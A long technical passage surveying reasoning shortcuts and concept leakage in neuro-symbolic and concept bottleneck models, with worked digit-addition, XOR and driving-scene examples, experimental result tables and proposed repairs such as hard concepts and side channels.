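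The theorem counts only groundings that are certain about every concept, but a network can also mix them. When there is a pedestrian in the road, it might give "red light" a probability of 1 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5. The probability of "stop" is still 1. In DeepProbLog, a mixture of groundings that fit also fits if the network can express it, so two such groundings can produce infinitely many in between. The network can't express some mixtures because DeepProbLog predicts each concept independently. If it gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, for instance, the probability of "stop" is only 0.75.

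### The XOR example

XOR ("exclusive or") is a task small enough to show the whole count. The input shows two bits, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two combinations, (0,0) and (1,1), lead to label 0, and the other two lead to label 1. The formula gives 2² × 2² = 16 groundings that fit, out of 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. One of the 16 is the intended grounding, and the other 15 are shortcuts. The table shows two of these shortcuts.

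| True bits | Label | Shortcut that merges pairs | Shortcut that flips bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,1) | 1 | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,1) | 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) |

The first shortcut uses only two of the four combinations and no longer distinguishes (0,1) from (1,0). The second keeps all four distinct but mislabels every bit.

If the network must read each bit separately, as DeepProbLog's addition program does with its digits, its output for the first bit can no longer depend on the second. It can map a bit in only four ways: keep it, flip it, always report 0, or always report 1. The two constant maps fail because they give every input the same label. Keeping both bits is the correct grounding. Flipping both also gives the right labels, because two flips cancel out in an XOR, so it is the one remaining shortcut.

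With three bits, a network that reads the bits together has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 groundings that fit the labels. If it reads each bit separately with one shared map, only the correct grounding fits, because flipping all three bits changes the label.

Reading the digits separately has less effect when the rule is coarser. In one task from *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025), the system must say whether the sum of two digits is odd. A network can label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 and still always get the answer right. More generally, it can replace each digit with any digit of the same parity, or replace every digit with one of the opposite parity. For a shared network that reads the digits one at a time, that allows 2 × 5¹⁰ groundings, or about 19.5 million, even if the training data contain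 all 100 pairs.

### When labels are enough

Labels can identify the concepts if no shortcut fits. Bortolotti and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for models that also learn their rules. For systems with fixed rules, as Marconato and colleagues restate it in their 2026 overview, it has four assumptions:

- The true concepts are complete, in the sense defined earlier, and the data obey the rules.
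- Each input has exactly one true combination of concepts, which a sufficiently flexible network can recover from it.
- The rules are deterministic, so each combination leads to exactly one label.
- The rule layer gains nothing from mixing concepts. If two combinations lead to different labels, splitting the probability between them must leave every label with a lower probability than the better of the two combinations would give on its own.

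The last assumption, which Bortolotti and colleagues call extremality, is easiest to see in addition. If a network assigns probability 1 to the digits 0 and 1, the sum 1 also gets a probability of 1. If it splits its probability equally between "0 and 1" and "0 and 2", the sums 1 and 2 each get 0.5. Splitting the probability between these pairs therefore lowers the fit. DeepProbLog satisfies the assumption.

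Under these conditions, the theorem implies that if the shortcut count is zero, any system that fits the labels as well as possible has found the correct grounding on the training distribution. Extremality extends this conclusion from the counted groundings to their mixtures. Without it, a network might fit the labels perfectly by mixing groundings that would each fail alone.

The theorem describes the best possible fit with unlimited data, which a network trained on a finite dataset may not reach. It also assumes that the count is already zero, so it leaves the main difficulty unsolved. For a network that reads everything together, the count can be zero only if the rules leave almost no ambiguity.

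Some results do cover finite data. The overview describes work by Wang and colleagues from 2023 on systems that apply one network to each of k parts of the input. They ask whether the label always changes when all k parts change from one shared value to another. Adding two digits passes this test, since two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8, but two-bit XOR fails because 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1. If the rules pass, the concept error is at most of the order of the label error to the power 1/k. With two digits and a label error of 1%, this bound is of the order of 10%. The argument requires training data that include such doubles. The sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 include none, so they allowed 59 shortcuts even though addition passes the test.

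The overview reports a 2024 negative result by Yang and colleagues for unrestricted networks. They measure how many concept combinations a label rules out on average. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is two if the labels are equally common. Unless the average reaches its maximum, which is three here, a network can have no label error and still have an arbitrarily large concept loss.

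In 2026, Takemura and colleagues described a quick test for some shortcuts. They treat the search for groundings as a constraint puzzle, like a Sudoku, and ask whether the solution is unique. For the solution to be unique, swapping two concept values must never turn one valid grounding into another. Two-bit XOR fails this test because swapping 0 and 1 turns the correct grounding into the shortcut that flips both bits. According to Marconato and colleagues, a task must pass this test to be free of shortcuts, but passing does not guarantee that it is. For example, the sums 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4 have exactly two solutions, the correct one and a shortcut that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. No single swap turns one into the other, so the sums pass the test despite the shortcut.

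### How often digit networks learn a shortcut

The theory shows that shortcuts can occur, but training might still tend to find the right concepts. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks.

The semantic loss uses the rules only during training, as a penalty:

SL = −log Σ_c 1{c and the correct label y obey the rules} p(c | x)

The sum is the total probability the network gives to concept combinations compatible with the correct label. When the rules fix one label per combination, this is the P in DeepProbLog's loss. In these experiments, a separate learned layer predicted the label from the concept scores, so the rules did not compute the answers.

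Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For example, "a or b" has degree a + b − ab. Training raises the degree to which the network's concepts and the correct label satisfy the rules. After training, the system takes the most likely concepts and chooses the label that best satisfies the rules.

All three systems have the same shortcuts in the count, because degrees of truth and probabilities both reduce to ordinary logic once every concept is exactly true or false. Switching systems therefore does not remove these shortcuts, although their mixtures can differ between systems.

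The first experiment used three-bit XOR and digit addition, with every combination of concepts in the training data. For each system, the researchers kept training models from new random starting points until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly, with a likelihood of at least 0.95. They then checked how many had learned a shortcut.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
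|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, bits read together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, digits read together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, inputs read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The XOR models received the true bits as input, so they had nothing to recognise. A network that copied the bits unchanged would have been correct, but none of the models that processed the bits together copied them.

The number of shortcuts is a poor guide to how likely they are, because training evidently favours some groundings over others and we can't tell which from the count. If training picked at random among the 5 × 10⁷⁸ groundings that fit the addition task, the correct one would practically never appear. But it appeared in about one in 30 of the DeepProbLog models, and more often with the semantic loss.

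The bottom row supports the original DeepProbLog demonstration, which ran one network on each image separately. In theory, this design has no shortcuts for addition when the data include all sums, and none appeared in the experiment.

### Missing combinations

The next experiments kept the separate reading but left many combinations of digits out of training. In the first, the 6,720 training examples covered only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits. Eight pairs contained only even digits (0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, each in both orders), and eight contained only odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, also in both orders).

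One shortcut for this task shifts every digit up by five, starting again from 0 after 9. A 0 becomes 5 and a 6 becomes 1, so 0 + 6 turns into 5 + 1, which is still 6. 4 + 8 becomes 9 + 3, which is still 12, and all the other training sums also come out right. But every digit is wrong, and a new pair such as 0 + 1 would give 11 instead of 1.

Each half of the data leaves one free choice. Once the network has settled on a reading for 8, the sums fix its readings for the other even digits. Six choices keep all of them between 0 and 9, and the same is true of the odd digits, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 groundings. (The paper's appendix counts 7 × 7 = 49. For the even digits, it allows the network to read an 8 as 2 or 9, which would push another digit outside the range from 0 to 9, and it wrongly excludes reading an 8 as 3.)

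The other experiments used the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The task was to find either the sum or the product. The table gives label F1 and then concept F1, both in percent and averaged over ten runs.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs, sum | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Three pairs, sum | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
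| Three pairs, product | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |

With the semantic loss, the models answered almost every sum correctly but got practically every digit wrong. Their near-zero concept scores are much worse than guessing, which would be right about one time in ten on the first task. A consistent wrong code, such as the five-place shift, would produce scores like these.

DeepProbLog's results are less clear-cut because its label F1 of 68.1 and 85.1 on the two addition tasks shows that many of its models did not fit the labels perfectly. By the strict definition, those models had not learned a shortcut, since better training could still improve them. They had wrong concepts and also gave a fair number of wrong answers.

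The products are enough to identify some digits but not others. Zero times anything is zero, so the pair of 0 and 2 gives the right product whatever the network reads for the 2. The logic tensor networks and the models trained with the semantic loss never recognised a 2, although their average concept scores look respectable. An average can therefore hide a concept that a network has not learned at all. Training the same networks on sums and products together raised concept F1 above 98% for all three systems.

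### Driving scenes

The digit tasks are artificial, and their missing combinations were chosen to allow shortcuts. BDD-OIA is closer to a real application. It contains about 16,000 training frames and 4,500 test frames from videos of real driving. Each frame has four labels for what the car may do: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. Annotators also marked 21 yes-or-no concepts in each frame, including traffic lights, obstacles and lane markings.

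Marconato and colleagues wrote rules that link the concepts to the actions and to one another. For example, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle, and a car that must stop may not move forward. They tested only DeepProbLog on this task because the other two systems do not guarantee compliance with the rules.

They compared it with versions that also used the concept labels and with CBM-AUC, a concept bottleneck model with additional unnamed concepts that predicts the actions from a weighted sum. The figures are average F1 scores on the test frames, in percent.

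| Model | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions only | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions and concepts | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| Network trained on concepts only, with rules added afterwards | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

Someone who looked only at the action predictions would choose the first model, which has by far the worst concepts. Ten runs of that model predict actions almost equally well, but their concept scores vary by several points. The theory predicts this variation if many different groundings fit the labels equally well.

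Shortcuts don't explain all of the concept error. Even a network trained directly on the concept labels reaches only about 60%, partly because the concepts are hard to see and partly because some labels are wrong. For turning left, annotators marked the relevant concepts as absent in many frames where they should have marked them as present. DeepProbLog's 39% should therefore be compared with 60%, and the gap of about 21 points is what it lost by learning from actions alone.

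The researchers also compared true and learned combinations of concepts on the training frames. For some actions, the model trained without concept labels had collapsed all the true combinations into one. For example, it predicted the same concepts whenever the car should stop, whatever the actual reason. The published averages do not show how often the model mistook a pedestrian for a red light, so the ambulance remains a thought experiment about what such a collapse could cause.

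Shortcuts are hard to avoid in this task because so many situations lead to the same action. By the researchers' count, 280 combinations of concepts lead to "stop" and 7 to "move forward". If all of them appeared in the data, the formula would give 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ groundings for these two actions, a number with almost 700 digits. Reading the inputs separately to avoid shortcuts is harder here than with two handwritten digits in separate images, because a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same frame.

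### Earlier signs and a benchmark

Researchers observed wrong groundings before they had a theory of them. Marconato and colleagues list the first DeepProbLog paper among the early observations. They also cite a 2021 paper in which Manhaeve and colleagues, who developed DeepProbLog, added a term to the training loss that rewards a network for using all the values of a concept about equally often. This improved the concepts that DeepProbLog learned, which suggests that its developers had seen networks use only a few values.

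Their coin experiment has the same ambiguity, because the labels "same" and "different" stay correct if the network swaps heads and tails throughout. This swap is the last remaining XOR shortcut in another form, and it is why the experiment also needed a few coins labelled with the side they show.

SATNet, a neural network layer introduced in 2019 that learns logical constraints from examples, failed more visibly. Its developers reported that it could solve Sudoku puzzles from pictures of the digits. Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training procedure had been supplying labels that linked the individual pictures to digits. When they removed these labels, SATNet solved none of the test puzzles. This was not strictly a reasoning shortcut, which is harder to notice because the answers remain right.

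In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a set of test tasks for studying shortcuts. It includes arithmetic, logic and driving tasks, with true concept labels for checking what a network has learned. In every task, the true concepts are enough to predict the label, so incomplete concepts can't explain a failure. The suite also includes a tool that counts a task's possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model.

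The 2026 overview finds many examples of shortcuts in published experiments but says that their frequency in real applications is difficult to gauge. Checking a deployed system for shortcuts requires true concept labels for at least some inputs, and when a system was trained without such labels, often nobody has collected them.

### When a shortcut does no harm

A reasoning shortcut does not make a system less accurate on the task it was trained for. An app that only adds handwritten digits can internally classify every 4 as a 9 without any loss to its users, as long as all the pairs it receives resemble those in its training data. Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts are not an issue when the only goals are accurate answers and compliance with the rules.

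Systems such as DeepProbLog follow the rules even when their predicates mean the wrong thing, because they choose a label that is consistent with the concepts they report. The semantic loss does not guarantee this consistency, with or without a shortcut.

But compliance in this sense depends only on the symbols in the program. An ambulance that drives towards a pedestrian because its network has labelled the pedestrian a red light is following its rule exactly. The rule is to go unless `pedestrian` is true, and in the program `pedestrian` is false. Wrong concepts could still produce correct behaviour on the original task because its rule didn't require distinguishing pedestrians from red lights, whereas the new rule does.

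The overview describes two other situations in which the distinction matters. Engineers may extend a trained system with a new concept, such as a stop sign, and a network whose "red light" already covers pedestrians may add stop signs to the same category. Engineers may also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has some property. Suppose they prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, and rely on the system's own network to determine when it is true. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the proof can be correct without guaranteeing that the car stops for people in the road.

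## Are leakage and wrong grounding the same failure?

Leakage and wrong grounding are different failures, although one model can have both. A leaky score can still fall on the correct side of the threshold for every image, whereas in a reasoning shortcut the network outputs the wrong value for a concept. Leaked information changes the answer only if a later layer can use it, but a shortcut can arise whenever several groundings satisfy the rules.

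Tests for leakage can miss a shortcut. Suppose pedestrians and red lights each appear in half of the images, independently of each other, and the network swaps the two concepts. Each reported concept is then right only half the time. But the wrong "pedestrian" score is as informative about whether to stop as a correct one, because the rule treats both concepts alike. CTL and ICL, the leakage measures from Parisini and colleagues, are therefore both zero. Rounding the concept scores doesn't help either, because the wrong scores can already be exactly 0 or 1.

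Other shortcuts do register as leakage. If the network reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian, the car still makes every decision correctly. The "red light" score then equals the label, so it carries all 0.81 bits of information about whether to stop. The true value of "red light" carries 0.31 bits, so the CTL for this concept is 0.62.

### Information in the probability of a fact

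DeepProbLog's rules receive probabilities, which are soft scores and can carry extra information like any others. If the network gives "pedestrian" the probability p and "red light" the probability r, the driving rule computes

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

Very different pairs of probabilities give the same result. The last column shows what happens if engineers reuse the same network in the ambulance, which stops only for pedestrians.

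| p (pedestrian) | r (red light) | P(stop), ordinary car | p − r | P(stop), ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.684 |

A network could use these three pairs as a code for a village, a suburb and a city centre. The ordinary car's rule produces 0.9 for all three pairs, so it can't distinguish them, but a learned layer could, for example by giving p a positive weight and r a negative one.

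The rule constrains the scores even less when one fact is certain. If r is 1, P(stop) is 1 for every value of p, and its derivative with respect to p, 1 − r, is zero. At a red light, training on labels therefore provides no gradient for the "pedestrian" score, which can carry any information without affecting the decision.

A fixed rule does not block all leaked information, though. Suppose drivers stop on 30% of the town images that show neither a pedestrian nor a red light, for reasons the program doesn't represent. The log loss on these images is lowest when P(stop) is 0.3, and the network can achieve this by giving "red light" a probability of 0.3 whenever it recognises a town. The rule can't decode an arbitrary code, but the network trains with the rule in place, so it can learn scores that the rule turns into better predictions.

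### A stop sign without a predicate

The town example breaks the completeness condition because the true values of the two concepts no longer determine when drivers stop. The condition also fails if the training images include stop signs, drivers always stop at them, and the program has no predicate for them.

Suppose an image contains a stop sign but no pedestrian or traffic light. Early in training, the network might give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.02 and "red light" 0.1, since the sign is red and stands at a junction. P(stop) is 0.118, although the label is "stop". If each concept has its own yes-or-no output, the derivative of the loss with respect to its raw score is about −0.75 for "red light" and −0.15 for "pedestrian". Training therefore pushes the "red light" score up about five times as strongly as the "pedestrian" score, until the network predicts "red light" at stop signs.

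When the concepts are complete, the correct grounding fits the labels as well as any shortcut, and a network may find it by luck. Here the concepts are incomplete, so the correct grounding fits the labels worse than a shortcut does. A network that correctly detected no pedestrian and no red light at a stop sign would give the label zero probability, making the loss infinite. Training on more photographs of stop signs would only reinforce the wrong meaning.

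Concept labels push in the opposite direction. Suppose training minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, as in a jointly trained CBM, but with the driving rule fixed. Both concepts are false in the stop-sign image, so the total loss for that image is

L = −log P(stop) − λ[log(1 − p) + log(1 − r)] = −log P(stop) − λ log(1 − P(stop))

The two concept terms combine because (1 − p)(1 − r) is the probability of not stopping. The loss is lowest when P(stop) = 1/(1 + λ). If "pedestrian" stays at zero, this is also the score for "red light":

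| λ | Best score for "red light" at a stop sign | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.9 | true (wrong) |
| 1 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 4 | 0.2 | false (correct) |

The same missing predicate can cause either failure, depending on λ. Weak concept supervision leads to wrong grounding, while strong supervision leads to leakage. In the leakage case, the concept is accurate after rounding, but its score is 0.2 for a stop sign and would be near 0 for an empty road. This difference has little effect under the fixed rule, because a stop probability of 0.2 would not normally make the car brake. But a learned layer could put its threshold below 0.2 and stop the car at every such sign.

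This calculation assumes that the network can recognise stop signs and set its scores freely. In Parisini and colleagues' "or" experiment, weaker concept supervision made the scores follow the label. This is a partial check on the calculation, although their concepts were complete and their label function was learned.

Whether the stop-sign network has a reasoning shortcut depends on the definition. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines a shortcut as reaching the highest possible likelihood on the training data without recovering the true concepts, which a network trained only on labels would do. But the counting theorem does not apply to the stop-sign network, because its concepts are incomplete. Marconato and colleagues write that all theoretical work on shortcuts relies on some version of the completeness assumption, and that the assumption can fail in practice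 when the set of concepts is too restrictive. They expect shortcuts to become more common when a model's concepts differ from those that generated the data, but call this case unexplored.

The theorems about shortcuts are weakest when the concepts have gaps, which leakage researchers such as Espinosa Zarlenga consider normal.

### When the rules are learned too

In a CBM trained without concept labels, the perception network and the readable layer can both go wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut.

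Their definition has to allow for harmless renaming. Without concept labels, the learned concepts are anonymous, and people have to name them afterwards by comparing them with labelled examples. If a network outputs 7 for every 3 and 3 for every 7, and the learned rules treat those outputs accordingly, somebody can swap the two names and recover the intended program. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if it meets two conditions:

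- Each learned concept matches one true concept, apart from its position in the list and a one-to-one renaming of its values.
- The learned rules undo this reordering and renaming, then give the same answers as the true rules.

A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. Its concepts, its rules, or both can be wrong.

Their example returns to the task of saying whether the sum of two digits is odd. This time the training pairs are either both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. A model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first:

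| First digit | Second digit | Model computes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 (even) |
| odd | odd | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 (even) |
| odd | even | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 (odd) |
| even | odd (never in training) | 0 − 1 = **−1** | 1 (odd) |

The model gets every training pair right but fails on every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. If the correct rule were built in, the same reduction would still give the right answer in the fourth row because the rule adds the two values, but the rule would not ensure that the concepts were correct.

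Joint shortcuts can far outnumber ordinary ones because the count includes every learnable set of rules. For the odd-or-even task with four possible digit values and all pairs in the training data, there are 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 111,000 joint ones. With eight possible values, there are about 260,000 ordinary shortcuts and about 5 × 10²⁰ joint ones.

Most of this difference comes from rules that the model never uses. With four possible digit values, the rules form a table with 16 entries, one for each pair. If the network reduces the digits to two symbols, it uses only four entries. Each of the other twelve can be set to "odd" or "even" without changing any answer, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 versions of the same shortcut. When Bortolotti and colleagues count all such versions as one, the totals fall to roughly 120 for four digit values and 4 million for eight. Joint shortcuts still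 outnumber ordinary ones, by a factor of about 2 for four values and about 16 for eight.

The unused entries matter once a person corrects a concept. If the network has only output 0 and 1, and someone replaces a 1 with the true digit 7, the model uses an entry that training never tested. The readable rules then mislead the reader, because they show a complete table in which most entries are arbitrary.

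### What the models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several systems on the odd-or-even task using all pairs of digits from 0 to 9. Every system read the two digits separately. DeepProbLog received the correct rule, and the others learned theirs. One, Deep Symbolic Learning, learns its concepts together with a truth table and evaluates the table with fuzzy logic. The researchers also built a version that uses probabilities instead. Another, the self-explaining neural network, uses a second network to weight its concepts and must be able to reconstruct the image from those concepts.

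To score the rules, they matched the learned symbols to the true digits as closely as possible, then fed true digits into the learned layer, much like the full intervention that leakage researchers use. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column shows the share of the ten digit symbols that the perception network did not use.

| System | Labels | Concepts | Rules | Unused symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
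| DeepProbLog, rule given | 0.99 | 0.43 | (fixed) | 36% |
| CBM without concept labels | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 66% |
| Self-explaining neural network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 1% |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 80% |
| Its probabilistic version | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 80% |

The labels are mostly right, but the learned rules do about as well as guessing when given the true digits. In the last two rows, the networks used only two of the ten symbols, as one would expect if they had reduced each digit to odd or even. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to find the simplest solution that fits. On computer-generated scenes of two to four objects, a CBM reached an F1 of 0.99 for the labels, 0.19 for the concepts and 0.01 for the rules.

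Ordinary addition has no joint shortcuts if the network reads the digits separately and sees every pair. As the theory predicts, a CBM without concept labels scored 0.99 for concepts and 1.00 for rules. But its training included a small extra term that encourages varied predictions. Without that term, the label score stayed at 0.98, while the concept score fell to 0.74 and the rule score to 0.37. The theorem requires a perfect fit, and a model that falls just short of one can evidently still be far from the intended model.

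They then repeated the odd-or-even task without any even-then-odd pairs in training. They trained some CBMs with labels for every digit, and for some they also trained the rule layer directly to produce the correct label from the true digits.

| Concept labels | Direct training of the rules | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
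| all | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| all | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing and indicates that the model consistently applies a wrong rule. The third row matters most for ordinary CBMs, which have concept labels. The network learns to identify each digit from these labels, but they don't determine how the rule layer handles combinations that were absent from training. A model can therefore identify concepts accurately and still learn readable but wrong rules.

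Some results from the leakage literature may be joint shortcuts. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's swapping experiment may be one such case, since its weakly supervised CBMs learned their own codes, which agreed with the true concepts about half the time. That figure alone doesn't establish a joint shortcut, because a model that had only reversed "true" and "false" for half its concepts would produce it too, and the definition of intended semantics allows such reversals. One would have to match the learned concepts to the true ones before testing the rules.

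### Rules that a network writes or selects

Another group of systems is designed to combine the accuracy of flexible networks with rules that people can read. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna et al., 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which writes a new rule for each input. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini et al., 2024) introduced the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), which learns a fixed set of rules and selects one for each input. In both systems, the rule receives only concept values, but a neural network with access to more information determines which rule applies.

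| System | What the rule receives | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Probabilities | A programmer |
| DCR | Truth degrees from 0 to 1 | Networks that read concept embeddings |
| CMR | Hard concept values in the experiments | A learned rulebook, from which a network that reads the raw input selects |

DCR represents each concept by a truth degree and an embedding, which can come from a concept embedding model. For each possible answer, two small networks take the embedding as input. One determines whether the concept appears in the rule as it is or with a "not" in front, and the other determines whether the concept is relevant. DCR then joins the relevant concepts with "and" and evaluates the rule on their truth degrees. For a picture of a banana, the rule might be "banana if yellow and not round", with "soft" left out as irrelevant.

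Barbiero and colleagues call the resulting decision "totally interpretable" because the rule runs on truth degrees. They also remark that the embeddings might hold more information than the truth degrees, and this information can reach the answer through the choice of rule. Suppose the truth degrees for "pedestrian" and "red light" are both correctly 0 on an empty road and at a stop sign. DCR could write these two rules:

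- On the empty road, "stop if there is a red light", which gives 0.
- At the stop sign, "stop if there is no red light", which gives 1.

Both answers are right and both concepts are accurate, but the decision depends on a stop sign that neither rule mentions. The network that writes the rule can get either answer from the same truth degrees by adding or removing a "not". A strange rule like the second one would be a warning to the reader, but DCR could reach the same answer with a longer, more plausible rule.

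Barbiero and colleagues describe DCR's overall behaviour by collecting the rules it generates for the training data and joining them with "or". Debot and colleagues object that DCR's overall behaviour can't be inspected, because it generates a rule for each example. They are right about new inputs, for which DCR can generate a rule that is not in the collection.

Barbiero and colleagues report that DCR can find known rules even without concept labels. They tested this on digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts when the network reads each digit separately, so success there is little evidence of how DCR would do on more ambiguous tasks. *CLMN* (2025) applies a design like DCR's to text, with one network for each concept's polarity and one for its relevance, both reading embeddings. According to the paper, a classifier that used only these rules would perform badly because it would not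 make full use of the text's feature vectors.

CMR's rules are easier to inspect because they are the same for every input. Each rule marks every concept as required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant. A selector network takes the raw input and assigns each rule a probability, and the model evaluates the rules on the predicted concepts. With full concept labels, CMR recovered all the correct rules in every run on digit addition and on a task with coloured digits.

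Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any neural network on a yes-or-no task, whatever its concepts are. The proof needs only three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be true, and one that requires every concept to be false. The selector picks the first rule to answer "yes" and a rule that the current concepts violate to answer "no". The concepts then have no influence on the answer, and the selector is what Debot and colleagues call "a proxy for y".

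To discourage this, they limit the number of rules and add a training term that favours rules resembling the concept values of the positive examples they apply to. The term makes the rules more meaningful, but the selector can still use information that the concepts lack. When the researchers removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from the addition task, leaving those for 2 to 9, CMR's accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 94.7%. The accuracy of three bottleneck models with nonlinear label functions fell from between 96.7% and 97.4% to between 72.5% and 77.6%.

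All of these models used hard concept values to avoid leakage through the scores, so CMR's advantage must come mainly from the selector. Without concepts for 0 and 1, for example, the sums 0 + 5 and 1 + 5 have the same true concept values: the second digit is a 5, and the first is none of the digits from 2 to 9. The rules for a sum of 5 and a sum of 6 can then have identical conditions, and only the selector can determine which answer is right. Someone reading the rulebook will see both rules but no reason for choosing between them.

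## Can training or design hold predicates to their names?

Repairs for leakage limit the information that a concept score can carry. Repairs for reasoning shortcuts reduce the number of wrong groundings that fit the training answers. Some methods do neither and only flag doubtful concepts for the user.

### Hard concepts and independent training

The simplest fix for leakage is to pass only "true" or "false" to the label function and train the two parts separately. The perception network is trained without the labels, so training doesn't reward it for encoding them. The label function is trained on the correct concept values, so it can't learn to decode extra information from the perception network's outputs.

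In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), a concept bottleneck model predicts by drawing combinations of true and false concepts according to the perception network's probabilities, applying the label function to each combination and averaging the results. This average has the same form as DeepProbLog's weighted sum over possible worlds.

This approach reduces accuracy, which Makonnen and colleagues attribute to the two parts being unable to exchange information during training. Rounding each score also discards the network's uncertainty, which can be useful. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* demonstrates this on artificial data in which the concept is impossible to determine for one of the two labels. Accuracy was 51.9% with hard concepts and 99.7% with soft scores.

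The same paper proposes a compromise called Monte-Carlo dropout. The perception network makes many predictions for each input, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and the model rounds the predictions before averaging them. Accuracy on the artificial data rose to 95.2%. On the parity task with missing digits, where anything above 50% indicates leakage, the method scored 50.2%, compared with 67.3% for ordinary soft scores. Averaging without rounding still gave 64.9%.

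Whether this removes leakage depends on how leakage is defined. In the artificial data, the concept's true value carries almost no information about the label, yet the averaged score predicts the label with 95% accuracy. That would be leakage under Parisini and colleagues' definition, even though the extra information is only the network's uncertainty about the concept.

Hard concepts can also convey unintended information when there are many of them, as with the random hyperplanes. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites this problem as a reason to look for a different design.

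### Chains of concepts and side channels

Havasi and colleagues trace the poor accuracy of hard models to two causes and propose a fix for each. One is that the perception network usually predicts every concept independently. "Fur" and "scales" exclude each other, but a network that is unsure which of them an animal has will give some probability to the animal having both. Only a soft label function can learn to correct for this.

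Their repair is an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts one after another and uses the earlier values as inputs for the later ones:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) × …

Once the model has sampled "fur", it can give "scales" a probability of zero. The researchers report that this significantly improved both concept accuracy and accuracy after interventions. The method is slow because the model must sample the concepts one at a time, and correcting one concept requires a special sampling procedure to update the others.

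The other cause is missing concepts. Here they add a side channel, a set of L unnamed concepts, each true or false, that the model learns on its own. Together these can carry at most L bits. In the driving example, one of them might represent a police officer with a raised hand, so the named concepts don't need to carry that information.

The user can also switch the side channel off. A small extra network then guesses the unnamed concepts from the named ones, so that the answer no longer uses anything else from the image. Comparing predictions with and without the side channel gives an estimate of completeness:

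C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

If the image and the concepts together supply 1 bit about whether to stop, and the named concepts alone supply 0.8 bits, then C is 0.8. A low C suggests that important concepts are missing.

Researchers disagree about the drawbacks of side channels. Havasi and colleagues say that theirs raised the accuracy of hard models without affecting concept predictions or interventions. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* cites their paper but says that side channels sacrifice interpretability and the ability to intervene. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) says that the remaining information is hard to interpret and to separate from the concepts. Havasi and colleagues accept that the unnamed concepts may be uninterpretable and recommend turning the side channel off when a person needs a full explanation.

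Espinosa Zarlenga classifies unrestricted side channels as a form of leakage, and his full-intervention loss makes them safer to use without removing them. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) defines a side-channel model as any model that predicts the label from the concepts plus other information about the input. By that definition CMR has a side channel too, because its selector uses the raw input to choose a rule.

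### Penalising surplus information

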